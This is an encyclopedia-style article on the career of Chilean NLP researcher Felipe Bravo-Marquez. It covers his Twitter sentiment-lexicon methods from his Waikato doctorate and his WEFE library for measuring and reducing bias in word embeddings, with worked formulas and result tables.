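# Felipe Bravo-Marquez: career and research in natural language processing

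## Who is Felipe Bravo-Marquez, and what posts has he held?

Felipe Bravo-Marquez is a Chilean computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. He is an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science (DCC) of the University of Chile, in Santiago, and directs the Data and Artificial Intelligence Initiative (IDIA) of the university's Faculty of Physical and Mathematical Sciences. He is also a researcher at two national centres, the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD) and the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). He is known mainly for two bodies of work. As a doctoral student at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, he developed methods for learning from tweets which words express approval, dislike or a particular emotion. After returning to Chile, he led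 the development of WEFE, a framework and software library for measuring and reducing bias in word embeddings.

Bravo-Márquez and Dunstan, in *Procesamiento de Lenguaje Natural*, define natural language processing as the design of methods and algorithms that take human language, written or spoken, as input or produce it as output. Sentiment analysis is the automatic detection of opinion or emotion in text. Its most common task is to decide a message's polarity, meaning whether it is positive, negative or neutral. One way to do this is with an opinion lexicon, a list of words each labelled with a polarity or an emotion. A program can look up "dreadful", find the label "negative" and count the word against the message. It can't score words missing from the list, which is a serious problem on Twitter, where people constantly coin slang and new spellings. A word embedding is a list of numbers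 that represents a word. A computer learns these numbers from large amounts of text, giving similar numbers to words used in similar contexts, such as "dreadful" and "awful". Embeddings can also pick up prejudice from the text. If nurses are usually mentioned alongside women, the numbers for "nurse" will reflect that association. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and is used to generate and analyse text. Bravo-Marquez wrote a history of language models, from the mathematician Claude Shannon to GPT-4, for a 2023 issue of *Bits de Ciencia*, the DCC's magazine.

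### From Santiago to Waikato

Bravo-Marquez earned two first degrees in engineering science at the University of Chile, one in 2009 with a specialism in computing and one in 2010 with a specialism in industrial engineering. He also received the professional titles of computer engineer and industrial engineer in 2010, and a master's degree in computer science in 2013. These dates come from *Felipe José Bravo Márquez*, his profile on the researcher portal of Chile's National Research and Development Agency (ANID). The profile attributes the industrial engineering title to the University of Waikato, which is almost certainly a data entry error. The same line gives the country as Chile, and CENIA's *Felipe Bravo Is Honored with the TWAS-LACREP Young Scientists Award 2022* places both engineering degrees and the master's at the University of Chile. Bravo-Marquez also says he first thought of going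 to New Zealand in October 2012, two years after the supposed Waikato degree.

While studying for his master's, he worked as a research engineer at Yahoo! Labs Latin America, the company's research laboratory in Chile. ANID lists the job as part time and dates it to 2011–2013, while CENIA says he worked there for three years. Both can be right if CENIA counted calendar years, but he would then have done much less than three years of full-time work.

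His research in this period began with finding similar documents. The oldest papers in ANID's list of his publications describe search tools for similar web documents and a system for detecting plagiarism. Soon afterwards, he published a paper on how opinion about elections changes on Twitter. In 2012 he was co-advising a student at the University of Santiago on sentiment analysis of tweets. In 2012 and 2013 he co-supervised another student, Edison Marrese-Taylor, who built an application to extract travellers' preferences from online opinions about tourism in Chile's Los Lagos region. This work gave him a rough topic for a doctorate before he had found a place to do it.

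Bravo-Marquez's doctoral place at the University of Waikato came out of a conversation at a conference. In October 2012 he presented work connected with his master's thesis at SPIRE, a conference in Cartagena, Colombia, on information retrieval (the study of how to search large collections of documents). One of the keynote speakers was Ian Witten of Waikato. Bravo-Marquez knew his name well from WEKA, a workbench of machine-learning programs from Witten's laboratory, and from the data mining textbook Witten had written with a colleague, Eibe Frank. Bravo-Marquez recounts in his doctoral thesis, *Acquiring and Exploiting Lexical Knowledge for Twitter Sentiment Analysis* (2017), that Witten asked about his plans during a brief chat and, on hearing that he was looking for a doctoral programme, suggested Waikato.

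Back in Chile, Bravo-Marquez wrote to Frank, who asked what he wanted to work on. He replied with what he later called "some vague ideas" about sentiment analysis on streams of tweets. On 18 December 2012 Bernhard Pfahringer, another member of the Waikato machine-learning group, wrote that he would be "very keen" to supervise a doctorate on that subject, although the two had never met. The paperwork took another year, and on 17 December 2013 the university's scholarships office told Bravo-Marquez that he had won a doctoral scholarship. The machine-learning group also paid for his conference travel. Witten took little part in what followed.

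His account also shows how closely he came to belong to the group. During the year of waiting, he borrowed the data mining textbook from the University of Chile's library and noticed that the last sentence of its acknowledgements described New Zealand as an idyllic place to have done the work. When he wrote his own acknowledgements, he had on his desk the new fourth edition, in which its authors thanked him. All this is his own recollection, from the opening pages of a thesis, where people tend to be generous. But he gives exact dates for the two emails and quotes from both, and nothing in the other records of his career conflicts with his account.

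He completed his thesis on sentiment analysis of tweets in July 2017, supervised by Pfahringer and Frank. He then stayed at the University of Waikato in Hamilton as a full-time research fellow until 2019, and developed much of his open-source software for analysing tweets during that time. According to CENIA, he still held an honorary research associateship at Waikato in 2022.

### The University of Chile

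Bravo-Marquez joined the DCC as a full-time academic in 2019. He started as an assistant professor, the title he carries in the byline of his article with the computer scientist Jocelyn Dunstan, and became an associate professor in August 2024, when the DCC announced his promotion. ANID's profile incorrectly lists him as an associate professor from 2019 to the present, although its list of press items about him includes the 2024 announcement.

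ANID lists Bravo-Marquez as the supervisor of six doctoral students at the University of Chile since 2019, two of whom had finished by 2023, and of eighteen master's students there. He co-supervises many of them with other academics. Two of the doctoral students worked with him and Bárbara Poblete, whom he thanked in his thesis as one of his former mentors and colleagues in Chile, and a third works with him and Dunstan.

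### IMFD, CENIA and IDIA

Bravo-Marquez holds posts at two research centres that each draw on several universities. Chilean academics often hold such a post alongside one in a university department. The older centre, IMFD, opened in June 2018. The University of Chile and the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile lead it, five other universities take part, and the Millennium Science Initiative, a programme of ANID, funds it. Its researchers study the basic problems of storing, querying and learning from data, and apply the results to scientific and social questions.

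He entered IMFD as a "young researcher" (*investigador joven*), a junior grade of membership. His byline with Dunstan gives him that title, while notices of his 2022 award call him simply a researcher of the institute. His work there has included consulting. In 2020 and 2021, under an agreement between IMFD and Chile's Supreme Court, he helped the court develop a program that classifies its rulings automatically. Under a second agreement, he advised the food company Agrosuper in 2022 on statistical experiments in production. In 2024 he advised the Inter-American Development Bank on using machine learning to predict educational alerts. The bank project is his latest dated work for IMFD in ANID's records. ANID also lists the institute among his projects but gives no dates, so the evidence that he is still a member in late 2026 is weaker than for his other two posts.

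CENIA, by contrast, is an independent non-profit corporation with its own staff. Its core funding is public. ANID's December 2024 fact sheet, *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA*, places it in the Centros Basales programme, through which the state supports centres of research excellence. The fact sheet names the Catholic University, the University of Chile, Federico Santa María Technical University and Adolfo Ibáñez University as sponsors. Each of the founding universities has one seat on the board, according to CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025). The other three seats go to a representative of Chilean industry, a representative of the principal researchers and the centre's director. CENIA sends ANID financial reports every quarter. It also earns its own income, which came to about $644,000 from private sources and public tenders in its third year.

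Bravo-Marquez was an associate researcher at CENIA in 2022 and became a principal researcher in March 2024. Principal researchers lead the centre's five research lines and help run the yearly assessment of other researchers' work, which counts when someone applies for promotion. He and Iván Sipirán, also of the University of Chile, lead the line on deep learning for vision and language, which has eight associate researchers in the CENIA report. The other lines cover neuro-symbolic AI (which combines neural networks with logic), AI modelled on the brain, machine learning that uses physics, and human-centred AI. He has also done some consulting at CENIA, on a chatbot that the telecommunications company Entel wanted for its technicians in 2024. He still held the post in September 2026, when CENIA's public research page, *Líneas de investigación*, listed him and Sipirán as the line's principal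 researchers.

IDIA belongs to a single faculty, the Faculty of Physical and Mathematical Sciences, and aims to bring together work on data and AI from across the faculty. Astronomers, seismologists and climate researchers there all depend on large datasets. The faculty recruits academics directly for IDIA. In March 2025 a job notice, *Faculty Positions in Computer Science and Data & AI*, invited applications for two full-time assistant professorships in the DCC and IDIA, in areas from data engineering to the ethics of AI. The notice uses "institute" for IDIA, but IDIA's own website still used "initiative" in 2026.

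The faculty announced in November 2024 that Bravo-Marquez had become IDIA's director. ANID lists a directorship at the University of Chile starting in 2025, which may be his first full year in the post. November 2024 is the better date because the ANID entry is careless. It omits IDIA's name and gives the faculty the name of the one at Waikato where he had been a research fellow. The profile lists the directorship as current and has been updated this year, since it includes a master's student who finished in 2026. He therefore probably still directs IDIA at the end of 2026.

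### The 2022 award

In November 2022, Bravo-Marquez received the TWAS-LACREP Young Scientists Award in the engineering sciences. TWAS, the World Academy of Sciences, promotes science in developing countries. LACREP, its office for Latin America and the Caribbean, gives the award each year to young researchers from the region. The ceremony was to take place at the Brazilian Academy of Sciences in Rio de Janeiro and include a talk by Bravo-Marquez on his work.

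Two of the institutions that employ him, CENIA and the DCC, published the grounds for the award with different emphases. CENIA said TWAS honoured his contributions to natural language processing, his open-source software, the international competitions he had organised and his outreach. The outreach included lectures at universities in Chile and abroad and recorded lectures in Spanish on YouTube, which then had more than 75,000 views. The DCC's version, which ANID reproduces, lists the quality of his research, the number of citations to his papers (more than 2,300, according to CENIA), WEFE, and a competition earlier that year in which the entrants' programs had to detect Spanish words whose meaning had changed over time. It does not mention the YouTube lectures.

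The DCC also wrote that TWAS had recognised him as the most outstanding young scientist in the region, which overstates a prize confined to one group of disciplines. In an interview published by CENIA, Bravo-Marquez said only that LACREP had chosen him as the region's most outstanding scientist "in engineering".

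## What did his doctoral research at Waikato find?

Bravo-Marquez's doctoral research showed that a program can learn to tell positive tweets from negative ones without anyone labelling tweets, by using a list of words of known polarity and a large collection of ordinary tweets. His supervisors, Pfahringer and Frank, co-wrote the resulting 2015 and 2016 papers, which his 2017 thesis brings together.

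The usual way to build a polarity classifier is to pay people to label thousands of tweets and then train on them. Bravo-Marquez saw two problems with this: labelling is slow and expensive, and the labels don't carry over well to other subjects or later periods. "Small" is positive in a tweet about a queue but negative in one about a hotel room, and new expressions such as #PrayForParis can appear overnight. Opinion lexicons help when labelled tweets are scarce, but people have to label those too, and most hand-made ones miss much of Twitter's vocabulary.

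Researchers already had a method for dealing with the labelling problem called distant supervision, in which a rule assigns the labels. The best-known rule for Twitter labels a tweet with a smiling emoticon as positive and one with a frowning emoticon as negative, then deletes the emoticon so that the classifier learns from the words. But only about 7.6% of the tweets in Bravo-Marquez's samples had a usable emoticon. People rarely use emoticons in political tweets, and emoticons can mislead, as in "sad... tragic... for you at least :)".

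### Word-sentiment associations

Bravo-Marquez's first method uses emoticon-labelled tweets to build a larger lexicon. A part-of-speech tagger first marks each word in the tweets as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, so the lexicon can have separate entries for "fine" in "I'm fine" and in "a parking fine". Each entry gets a probability of being positive, negative or neutral.

Those probabilities depend largely on two scores. One is PMI-SO (pointwise mutual information semantic orientation), which the researcher Peter Turney introduced in 2002. It compares how often a word appears in positive and negative tweets:

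PMI-SO(w) = log₂ [(positive tweets with w × all negative tweets) ÷ (negative tweets with w × all positive tweets)]

If a word appears in 40 of 1,000 positive tweets and 5 of 1,000 negative ones, its score is log₂(40/5), or 3. A word equally common in both groups scores zero. In one collection Bravo-Marquez used, "congrats" averaged 2.9 and "upset" averaged −3.2.

The other score, SGD-SO, comes from a classifier that gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a tweet. A positive total means a positive prediction. The classifier goes through the tweets one at a time and adjusts its weights whenever a prediction is wrong or only narrowly right, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. Formally, it tries to minimise

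(λ/2)‖w‖² + Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

where x records the words in a tweet, y is +1 for a positive tweet and −1 for a negative one, w holds the weights, b is a constant and λ sets the penalty for large weights. PMI-SO treats each word separately. An SGD-SO weight also depends on the other words in the tweets, so a word that merely tends to appear beside "happy" need not get all the credit for "happy".

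Bravo-Marquez recorded both scores after every 1,000 tweets. He then trained a second classifier on the scores' averages and variability and each word's part of speech. The training words came from four hand-made lexicons, which he merged after removing 1,074 words on which they disagreed. The classifier could then label thousands of words that were in none of the lexicons.

Bravo-Márquez, Frank and Pfahringer presented the first version in *Positive, Negative, or Neutral* (2015) at IJCAI, a major conference on artificial intelligence. They reported that it sorted words into the three classes better than semantic orientation alone. In the thesis, the full method raised kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.31 to 0.35 on 1.6 million emoticon-labelled tweets. The gain came from recognising neutral words, where kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.33. The full method and PMI-SO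 both scored 0.54 at separating positive words from negative ones.

A longer version appeared in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* as *Building a Twitter opinion lexicon from automatically-annotated tweets* (Bravo-Marquez, Frank and Pfahringer, 2016). The researchers also used tweets without emoticons. A classifier trained on emoticon-labelled tweets estimated the probability that each of these tweets was positive. A tweet with a 70% chance of being positive counted as 0.7 of a positive tweet and 0.3 of a negative one.

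In a more practical test, Bravo-Marquez examined whether the new lexicons helped to classify whole tweets. He used three collections labelled by hand: SemEval (7,299 tweets), 6HumanCoded (2,289) and Sanders (1,224). He compared his lexicons with two established tools. SentiWordNet is a lexicon derived from a database of formal English, while SentiStrength combines a lexicon that includes informal words with rules for negation and emphasis. He measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive tweet above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

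SentiWordNet scored between 0.70 and 0.76 on the three collections, and SentiStrength between 0.78 and 0.81. The new lexicons, combined with the hand-made one, scored 0.83 or 0.84. They clearly outperformed SentiWordNet on every collection, but the results against SentiStrength were more mixed. On 6HumanCoded, which SentiStrength's developers had used to evaluate it, SentiStrength had the higher kappa, 0.52 against 0.49, though the difference was not statistically significant.

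The hand-made lexicons listed "ill" as negative, but people on Twitter also write "ill" for "I'll". The tagger had marked no other training word as that kind of contraction, so the classifier learned to treat nearly all such contractions as negative. Bravo-Marquez fixed this by removing training words that the classifier got wrong in cross-validation, where each word is tested by a classifier trained without it. Removing them improved kappa on 6HumanCoded but lowered it for most of the lexicons on Sanders, so some of the removed words had probably been useful.

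### The tweet centroid model

The tweet centroid model builds a lexicon from tweets that have no sentiment labels, not even labels derived from emoticons. Like a word embedding, it represents a word by the contexts in which people use it. Tweets are short enough that the whole message can serve as the context.

Each tweet first becomes a vector, a list of numbers recording how often each word in the vocabulary appears in it. A word's vector is the average, or centroid, of the vectors of all the tweets that contain it. If M(w) is the set of those tweets and x(t) is the vector of tweet t, then

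vector of w = (1 ÷ |M(w)|) × Σ x(t), summed over the tweets in M(w)

If "lol" appears in only two tweets, "lol happy" and "lol good", its vector has a 1 for "lol", a half for "happy", a half for "good" and zeros elsewhere. A classifier trained on the vectors of words with known polarity can label the rest by polarity.

Bravo-Marquez, Frank and Pfahringer tested this in *From unlabelled tweets to Twitter-specific opinion words*, a short paper at the 2015 SIGIR conference on information retrieval. In a random sample of 2.5 million English tweets, they counted individual words and also words from 1,000 clusters, groups of words with similar uses that an earlier project had derived from about 56 million tweets. The classifier worked best with both kinds of count, correctly labelling 79% of words as positive or negative, compared with 58% for always answering "negative". Accuracy fell to 65.5%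 when neutral words were included.

The new entries included "christamas" as positive and "comercials" as negative, misspellings that an ordinary dictionary wouldn't contain. Adding the new lexicon to the hand-made one raised AUC on whole tweets from 0.78 or 0.79 to between 0.83 and 0.84. A lexicon built from the 1.6 million emoticon tweets, with the emoticons removed, performed less well. The authors concluded that a collection chosen for its emotional content isn't necessarily better than a random one. But the random sample was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the tweets were chosen.

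In the thesis, Bravo-Marquez also compared the centroids with word vectors built by a standard method, positive pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. With 3.2 million tweets and only word counts as input, the centroids gave 63.4% accuracy on the three-way task, compared with 57.0% for the standard vectors.

### Carrying labels between words and tweets

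Both methods so far produce lexicons. To classify whole tweets with them, Bravo-Marquez still had to train a final classifier on hand-labelled tweets. The centroid model offered a way to avoid this. Its vectors for words and tweets have the same format, so a classifier trained on words can be applied directly to tweets.

In the simplest version, Bravo-Marquez used two million tweets to calculate one centroid for each word in AFINN, a hand-made list of positive and negative words that includes slang. This gave only about 2,500 training examples, and the resulting classifier performed worse than one trained on emoticon-labelled tweets.

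He solved this by splitting each word's tweets into groups. If "awesome" appears in 2,000 tweets, the program divides them into 100 groups of 20 and averages each group separately, producing 100 positive training examples instead of one. With groups of 20, the two million tweets yielded about 108,000 examples, and AUC on SemEval rose from 0.779 to 0.844, compared with 0.802 for the emoticon method. Large groups give too few examples, while very small ones contain too little context.

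Bravo-Marquez also transferred labels from tweets to words. He trained classifiers on each of the three hand-labelled collections and applied them to the centroids of AFINN words, whose polarity he already knew. AUC ranged from 0.864 to 0.930, compared with 0.757 to 0.861 for PMI-SO. The comparison also reflects a difference in data, since the centroids drew on two million extra unlabelled tweets and PMI-SO used only the few thousand labelled ones. But the ability to use those extra tweets is itself a practical advantage of the centroid method.

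### Annotate-Sample-Average

The last method, Annotate-Sample-Average (ASA), also turns a word list into training examples, but it groups tweets by sentiment instead of by word. It puts every tweet with a positive word into one pool and every tweet with a negative word into another. To make a positive example, it draws several tweets at random from the positive pool, averages their vectors and labels the result "positive". It makes negative examples the same way from the negative pool. The user decides how many of each to make, which avoids the surplus of positive examples that Twitter data usually produces.

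ASA depends on the assumption that a tweet with a positive word is more likely to be positive than negative, and that a tweet with a negative word is more likely to be negative. Bravo-Marquez checked this on 4,000 hand-labelled tweets, half positive and half negative. He found that 66% of the tweets with a positive word were positive and 76% of those with a negative word were negative.

A single tweet from the positive pool is therefore a rather unreliable example, and averaging several is meant to help. Suppose 70% of the tweets in the pool really are positive and the program draws five. The chance that exactly three are positive is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 0.309. For exactly four it is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 0.360, and for all five it is 0.7⁵, or 0.168. The chance of a positive majority is the sum of these, 0.837, which matches the thesis's table of sampling probabilities. It rises only to 0.850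 for ten tweets, partly because a five–five tie doesn't count as a majority, and reaches 0.998 for fifty. At the 66% that Bravo-Marquez measured, a draw of five would have a positive majority about 78% of the time.

The reasoning comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote becomes more reliable as more voters take part, provided that each is right more often than not and votes independently. In the experiments, performance peaked at ten tweets per example and then declined, although the theorem alone implies that larger samples are always better. On SemEval, AUC was 0.787 with one tweet per example, 0.840 with ten and 0.721 with a thousand. Averages of very many tweets all look alike, so a classifier has little to learn from them.

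Tweets with both positive and negative words also complicate the voting argument. Excluding them made the pools much purer, with 82% of the positive pool and 90% of the negative pool correctly labelled, but the classifiers performed better when they were included. Bravo-Marquez's explanation is that real tweets often contain both kinds of word, so a classifier needs examples of them.

Bravo-Marquez, Frank and Pfahringer (2016), in *Annotate-Sample-Average (ASA)*, reported that the tuned method significantly outperformed both emoticon labels and a simpler rule that labels each tweet by the polarity of its words. The thesis gives these AUC figures for classifiers built from samples of two million unlabelled tweets:

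| Source of training examples | Number of examples | 6HumanCoded | Sanders | SemEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emoticons | 152,179 | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Polarity of words in the tweet | 975,708 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| One centroid per word | 2,488 | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.779 |
| Partitioned centroids, groups of 20 | 107,563 | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.844 |
| ASA, ten tweets per example | 20,000 | 0.845 | 0.812 | 0.840 |

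ASA nearly matched the partitioned centroids with less than a fifth as many examples. It beat emoticons by around four points on two of the collections but only about one on Sanders. These figures somewhat favour both new methods, because Bravo-Marquez identified the best settings from results on the same three collections. Reassuringly, of the sample sizes he compared, ten tweets per example worked best on all three.

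### Limits and later methods

ASA and the centroid methods mostly ignore word order. A tweet beginning "Not happy" goes into ASA's positive pool because it contains "happy", and sarcasm causes similar mistakes. Bravo-Marquez found that ASA handled negation and "but" clauses poorly. For example, it classified a tweet as negative when the writer had English the next day but wasn't bothered by it. However, ASA learned some expressions beyond its word list. It correctly classified a tweet as negative when the writer had tickets to a game and nobody to go with, although the tweet contained no negative word from AFINN.

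The lexicons only partly account for context. They can separate "fine" the adjective from "fine" the noun, but "small" gets a single entry as an adjective, whether it describes a queue or a hotel room. The tests on whole tweets also left out neutral messages, which a program monitoring Twitter would encounter constantly. Changing language was one of the reasons for the research, but Bravo-Marquez left for future work any versions that update themselves from a live stream of tweets.

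In one experiment in the thesis, word embeddings worked better than centroids for building an emotion lexicon. The experiment was part of his work with the Canadian researcher Saif Mohammad, which extended the research from polarity to emotions. The embeddings, which a small neural network had learned from the tweets, scored 0.47 on a measure that balances missed emotions against false ones, compared with at most 0.43 for the centroid features. A lexicon built partly from centroids also gave the token "17.00" a 99% probability of expressing surprise, because users had retweeted a raffle announcement with a 17.00 deadline around 200 times and "raffle" was on the list of surprise words. A lexicon built only from the embeddings didn't make this mistake.

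Neural networks have since changed how people classify sentiment. A user can now describe the categories to a large language model, give it a tweet and ask for a label, often without supplying any training examples. The model processes each word in the context of the whole message, so it handles negation and "but" clauses much better, though it can still misclassify sarcastic tweets. Researchers still need hand-labelled tweets to measure its accuracy.

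## What did he build after the doctorate, and with whom?

As a research fellow at Waikato, Bravo-Marquez moved from studying the polarity of words to studying the strength of emotions. In 2017 he and Saif Mohammad organised a shared task, a competition in which research teams write programs for the same problem and test them on the same data. Each program received a tweet and one of four emotions (anger, fear, joy or sadness) and had to predict how strongly the writer felt it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty-two teams took part, and the best system's predictions had a correlation of 0.747 with scores given by people, where 1 is a perfect match.

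People find it hard to score emotions consistently, so the organisers used best–worst scaling. Annotators saw four tweets at a time and picked the one that expressed an emotion most strongly and the one that expressed it least. If they judged a tweet 24 times, calling it the angriest 15 times and the least angry 3 times, its score would be (15 − 3)/24, or 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. That becomes 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 1.

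Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez, Mohammad Salameh and Svetlana Kiritchenko then ran a larger competition at SemEval, an annual series of shared tasks. SemEval-2018 Task 1 covered English, Arabic and Spanish, and 75 teams entered. Besides the intensity of emotions, the systems had to predict how positive or negative the writer felt overall and which of eleven emotions a tweet expressed. The organisers also tested the systems on sentences that differed only in the gender or race a name or word suggested, and several systems consistently gave one group slightly higher scores.

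Bravo-Marquez put much of his software into AffectiveTweets, a package for WEKA that he published in 2019 with Frank, Pfahringer and Mohammad. The package converts tweets into numbers, such as word counts and lexicon scores, that WEKA's classifiers can use. According to ANID, it includes the core of his doctoral code for building lexicons. He also contributed language-processing modules to WekaDeeplearning4j, which adds neural networks to WEKA.

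His other project from this period was a study of Māori words in New Zealand English, with the linguist Andreea Calude, the student David Trye and the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan. They collected tweets containing Māori words that most New Zealanders know, but many were irrelevant because some of the words have other uses. For example, "mana" is also a term in video games, and Moana is a Disney character. They labelled a sample by hand and trained a classifier to filter out the irrelevant tweets. In 2020 they published a second paper, on hashtags that mix Māori and English.

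### WEFE: comparing tests of bias

After returning to Chile, Bravo-Marquez developed WEFE with Jorge Pérez, a colleague at the DCC, and Pablo Badilla, a master's student they co-supervised. They designed it to make existing tests of bias in word embeddings comparable, and presented it at IJCAI (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, 2020). Some tests compared two social groups using two lists of words, while others used a single list or allowed more than two groups, and their scores were on different scales. Researchers had also tended to publish a test alongside their own method for reducing bias, so a method could do well on that test and badly on another.

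WEFE gives all the tests the same kind of input, called a query. A query contains target sets, which are lists of words for social groups, and attribute sets, which are lists of words for traits, jobs or subjects. One query might pair words for women and men with words for science and art. Each test, or metric, has a template stating how many sets of each kind it needs. If a query has too many sets, WEFE splits it into smaller queries that fit the template.

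Take a query about gender and career with one word in each set: "he" and "she" as targets, "office" and "home" as attributes. Real sets contain more words, and real embeddings often have 300 numbers per word. The vectors here are invented and have only two:

he = (1, 0), she = (0, 1), office = (0.8, 0.6), home = (0.6, 0.8)

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each target word w it calculates

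d(w) = average similarity to the first attribute set − average similarity to the second

and then subtracts the total for one group from the total for the other. "He" has a similarity of 0.8 to "office" and 0.6 to "home", so d(he) is 0.2. For "she" the figures are reversed and d(she) is −0.2. The WEAT score is 0.2 − (−0.2), or 0.4. A score of 0 would mean no difference between the groups. WEFE also offers WEAT's "effect size", which divides the difference between the groups' averages by the spread of the individual d values.

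Relative Norm Distance (RND) uses straight-line distance and takes one attribute set at a time, so WEFE splits the query in two. "Office" is 0.63 from "he" and 0.89 from "she", a difference of −0.26. For "home", the difference is +0.26.

Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB) trains a classifier to tell the two attribute sets apart and applies it to the target words. Suppose the classifier gives "he" a 0.3 probability of belonging with "home" and "she" a probability of 0.7. In an unbiased embedding the two words would have equal shares, 0.5 each. RNSB measures the departure from equality with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

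0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.08

The same four vectors have now scored 0.4, ±0.26 and 0.08 on different metrics. Comparing those numbers directly would be meaningless, so WEFE compares rankings. For each metric, it scores every embedding on every query, averages the absolute values of the scores, and ranks the embeddings from least to most biased. Researchers can then check whether the rankings agree across metrics.

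In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) pointed out a flaw in WEFE's version of RNSB. The metric compares all the target words with one another and ignores which group they belong to. Merging the lists of words for men and women would leave the score unchanged, so differences among the women's words alone can count as bias. Katô and Miyao averaged the probabilities within each group before computing the score.

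### What the 2020 comparison found

Badilla and colleagues ranked seven publicly available embeddings with 25 queries: seven on gender, nine on ethnicity and nine on religion. They took the word lists from earlier studies. Two of the embeddings were versions of word2vec trained on Google News: the original and one from which other researchers had tried to remove gender bias. The last column ranks the embeddings by quality, using a separate benchmark of tasks such as judging how similar two words are.

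| Embedding | WEAT | WEAT effect size | RND | RNSB | Quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| word2vec, gender bias reduced | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| fastText, Wikipedia and news | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GloVe, Twitter | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| LexVec | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| word2vec, original | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

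The paper states that ConceptNet and fastText took the first two places on every metric, but its results put the altered word2vec ahead of fastText on three of the four. It reports no clear link between low bias and high quality.

Their main finding was that the metrics agreed fairly well about gender but much less about ethnicity and religion. In the published rankings, the average correlation between pairs of metrics is about 0.68 for gender, 0.46 for ethnicity and 0.27 for religion. These figures are rough because they cover only seven embeddings, but the drop is large. Someone choosing an embedding with little religious bias would get a different answer depending on the metric. The original word2vec, for example, came fourth on RND and last on RNSB.

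Removing gender bias from word2vec had little effect on its other biases, at least as measured by WEAT. Its average WEAT score fell from 0.90 to 0.16 for gender, but only from 0.53 to 0.52 for ethnicity, and rose slightly for religion. RND scores, however, fell sharply for all three. Later work by Bravo-Marquez's group suggests that much of this drop in RND came from a change in vector length.

### Reducing bias

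The first version of WEFE could only measure bias. Vaibhav Kumar and colleagues criticised this in *Fair Embedding Engine* (2020), which introduced a rival library. They also objected that WEFE accepted only metrics that fitted its query format. Bravo-Marquez announced a version with bias-reduction methods in October 2022. The restriction on metrics remains, as Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge in *WEFE* (2025), their paper on the library. By then the library had six metrics, or seven counting WEAT's effect size separately, and five bias-reduction methods, and users had downloaded it more than 42,000 times.

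The oldest of the five methods, Hard Debias, finds the direction that separates words such as "he" and "she" and removes it from words that should be neutral. If v is a word's vector and g is that direction, with length 1, the new vector is

v′ = v − (v·g)g

In the invented example, g runs from "she" to "he", and both "office" and "home" become (0.7, 0.7). They are now equally close to "he" and "she", so the WEAT score is 0. They are also identical, because removing one direction from a two-dimensional space leaves only one. Reducing bias can therefore also remove useful information, though the loss is much smaller in 300 dimensions.

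Multiclass Hard Debias handles more than two groups. Double Hard Debias first removes a direction related to word frequency. Half-Sibling Regression estimates the unwanted gender information in each vector and subtracts it. Repulsion Attraction Neutralization also changes which words are a word's neighbours, in response to Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who argued in 2019 that Hard Debias hides bias without fully removing it.

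Bravo-Marquez and another student, María José Zambrano, then used WEFE to check whether comparisons of these methods were fair. In *Unpacking Bias* (2024), they found that the usual set-up tested the methods on words already used to train them. All 40 target words in the gender tests were among the 44 words used to define gender for the methods. The tests also included "maid" and "heroine", which the methods are designed to leave unchanged because their meanings include gender.

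Some methods also rescale every vector to length 1 before reducing bias. When Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez applied only this step to a GloVe embedding, its RND score fell from 0.183 to 0.025, while its WEAT score didn't change. A method could therefore appear to remove most of the bias just by shortening the vectors. Hard Debias includes this step, which probably explains much of the fall in word2vec's RND scores for ethnicity and religion in the 2020 study.

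They proposed using the same words for every method, keeping the words used for learning separate from those used for testing, and restoring the vectors' original lengths before measuring bias. With these controls, the methods gave more consistent results. In a second paper, *Optimization of Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings* (2024), they also tuned each method's settings and tested the differences for statistical significance. Many recent methods were not significantly better than Hard Debias, from 2016.

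### Does bias in embeddings predict bias in applications?

The most serious objection to this kind of measurement is that an embedding's score may be a poor guide to bias in the programs people build with it. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this for WEAT in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made embeddings more or less biased, trained hundreds of models on them and measured whether the models worked less well for some groups. Some models detected hate speech in English or Spanish, and others performed coreference resolution in English, which means deciding whom a word such as "she" refers to.

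They found no reliable relationship. Coreference programs built on word2vec showed a moderate correlation with WEAT, but those built on fastText didn't, and hate-speech detection gave mixed or negative results. They advised researchers to test applications directly and use WEAT only to describe bias in human texts.

Katô and Miyao replied that the study had often compared different biases. One of its WEAT tests measured whether the embedding linked men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the coreference test was about jobs, such as whether a program treats a doctor as male by default. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings, taking WEAT's words from the application's test data. WEAT's correlation with bias in coreference rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard word lists.

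That is strong evidence that the choice of words matters, but for hate speech, WEAT's correlations stayed weak even after the words were matched. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so the program's decision depends on more than the words WEAT examines. Even for coreference, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 could produce a biased program.

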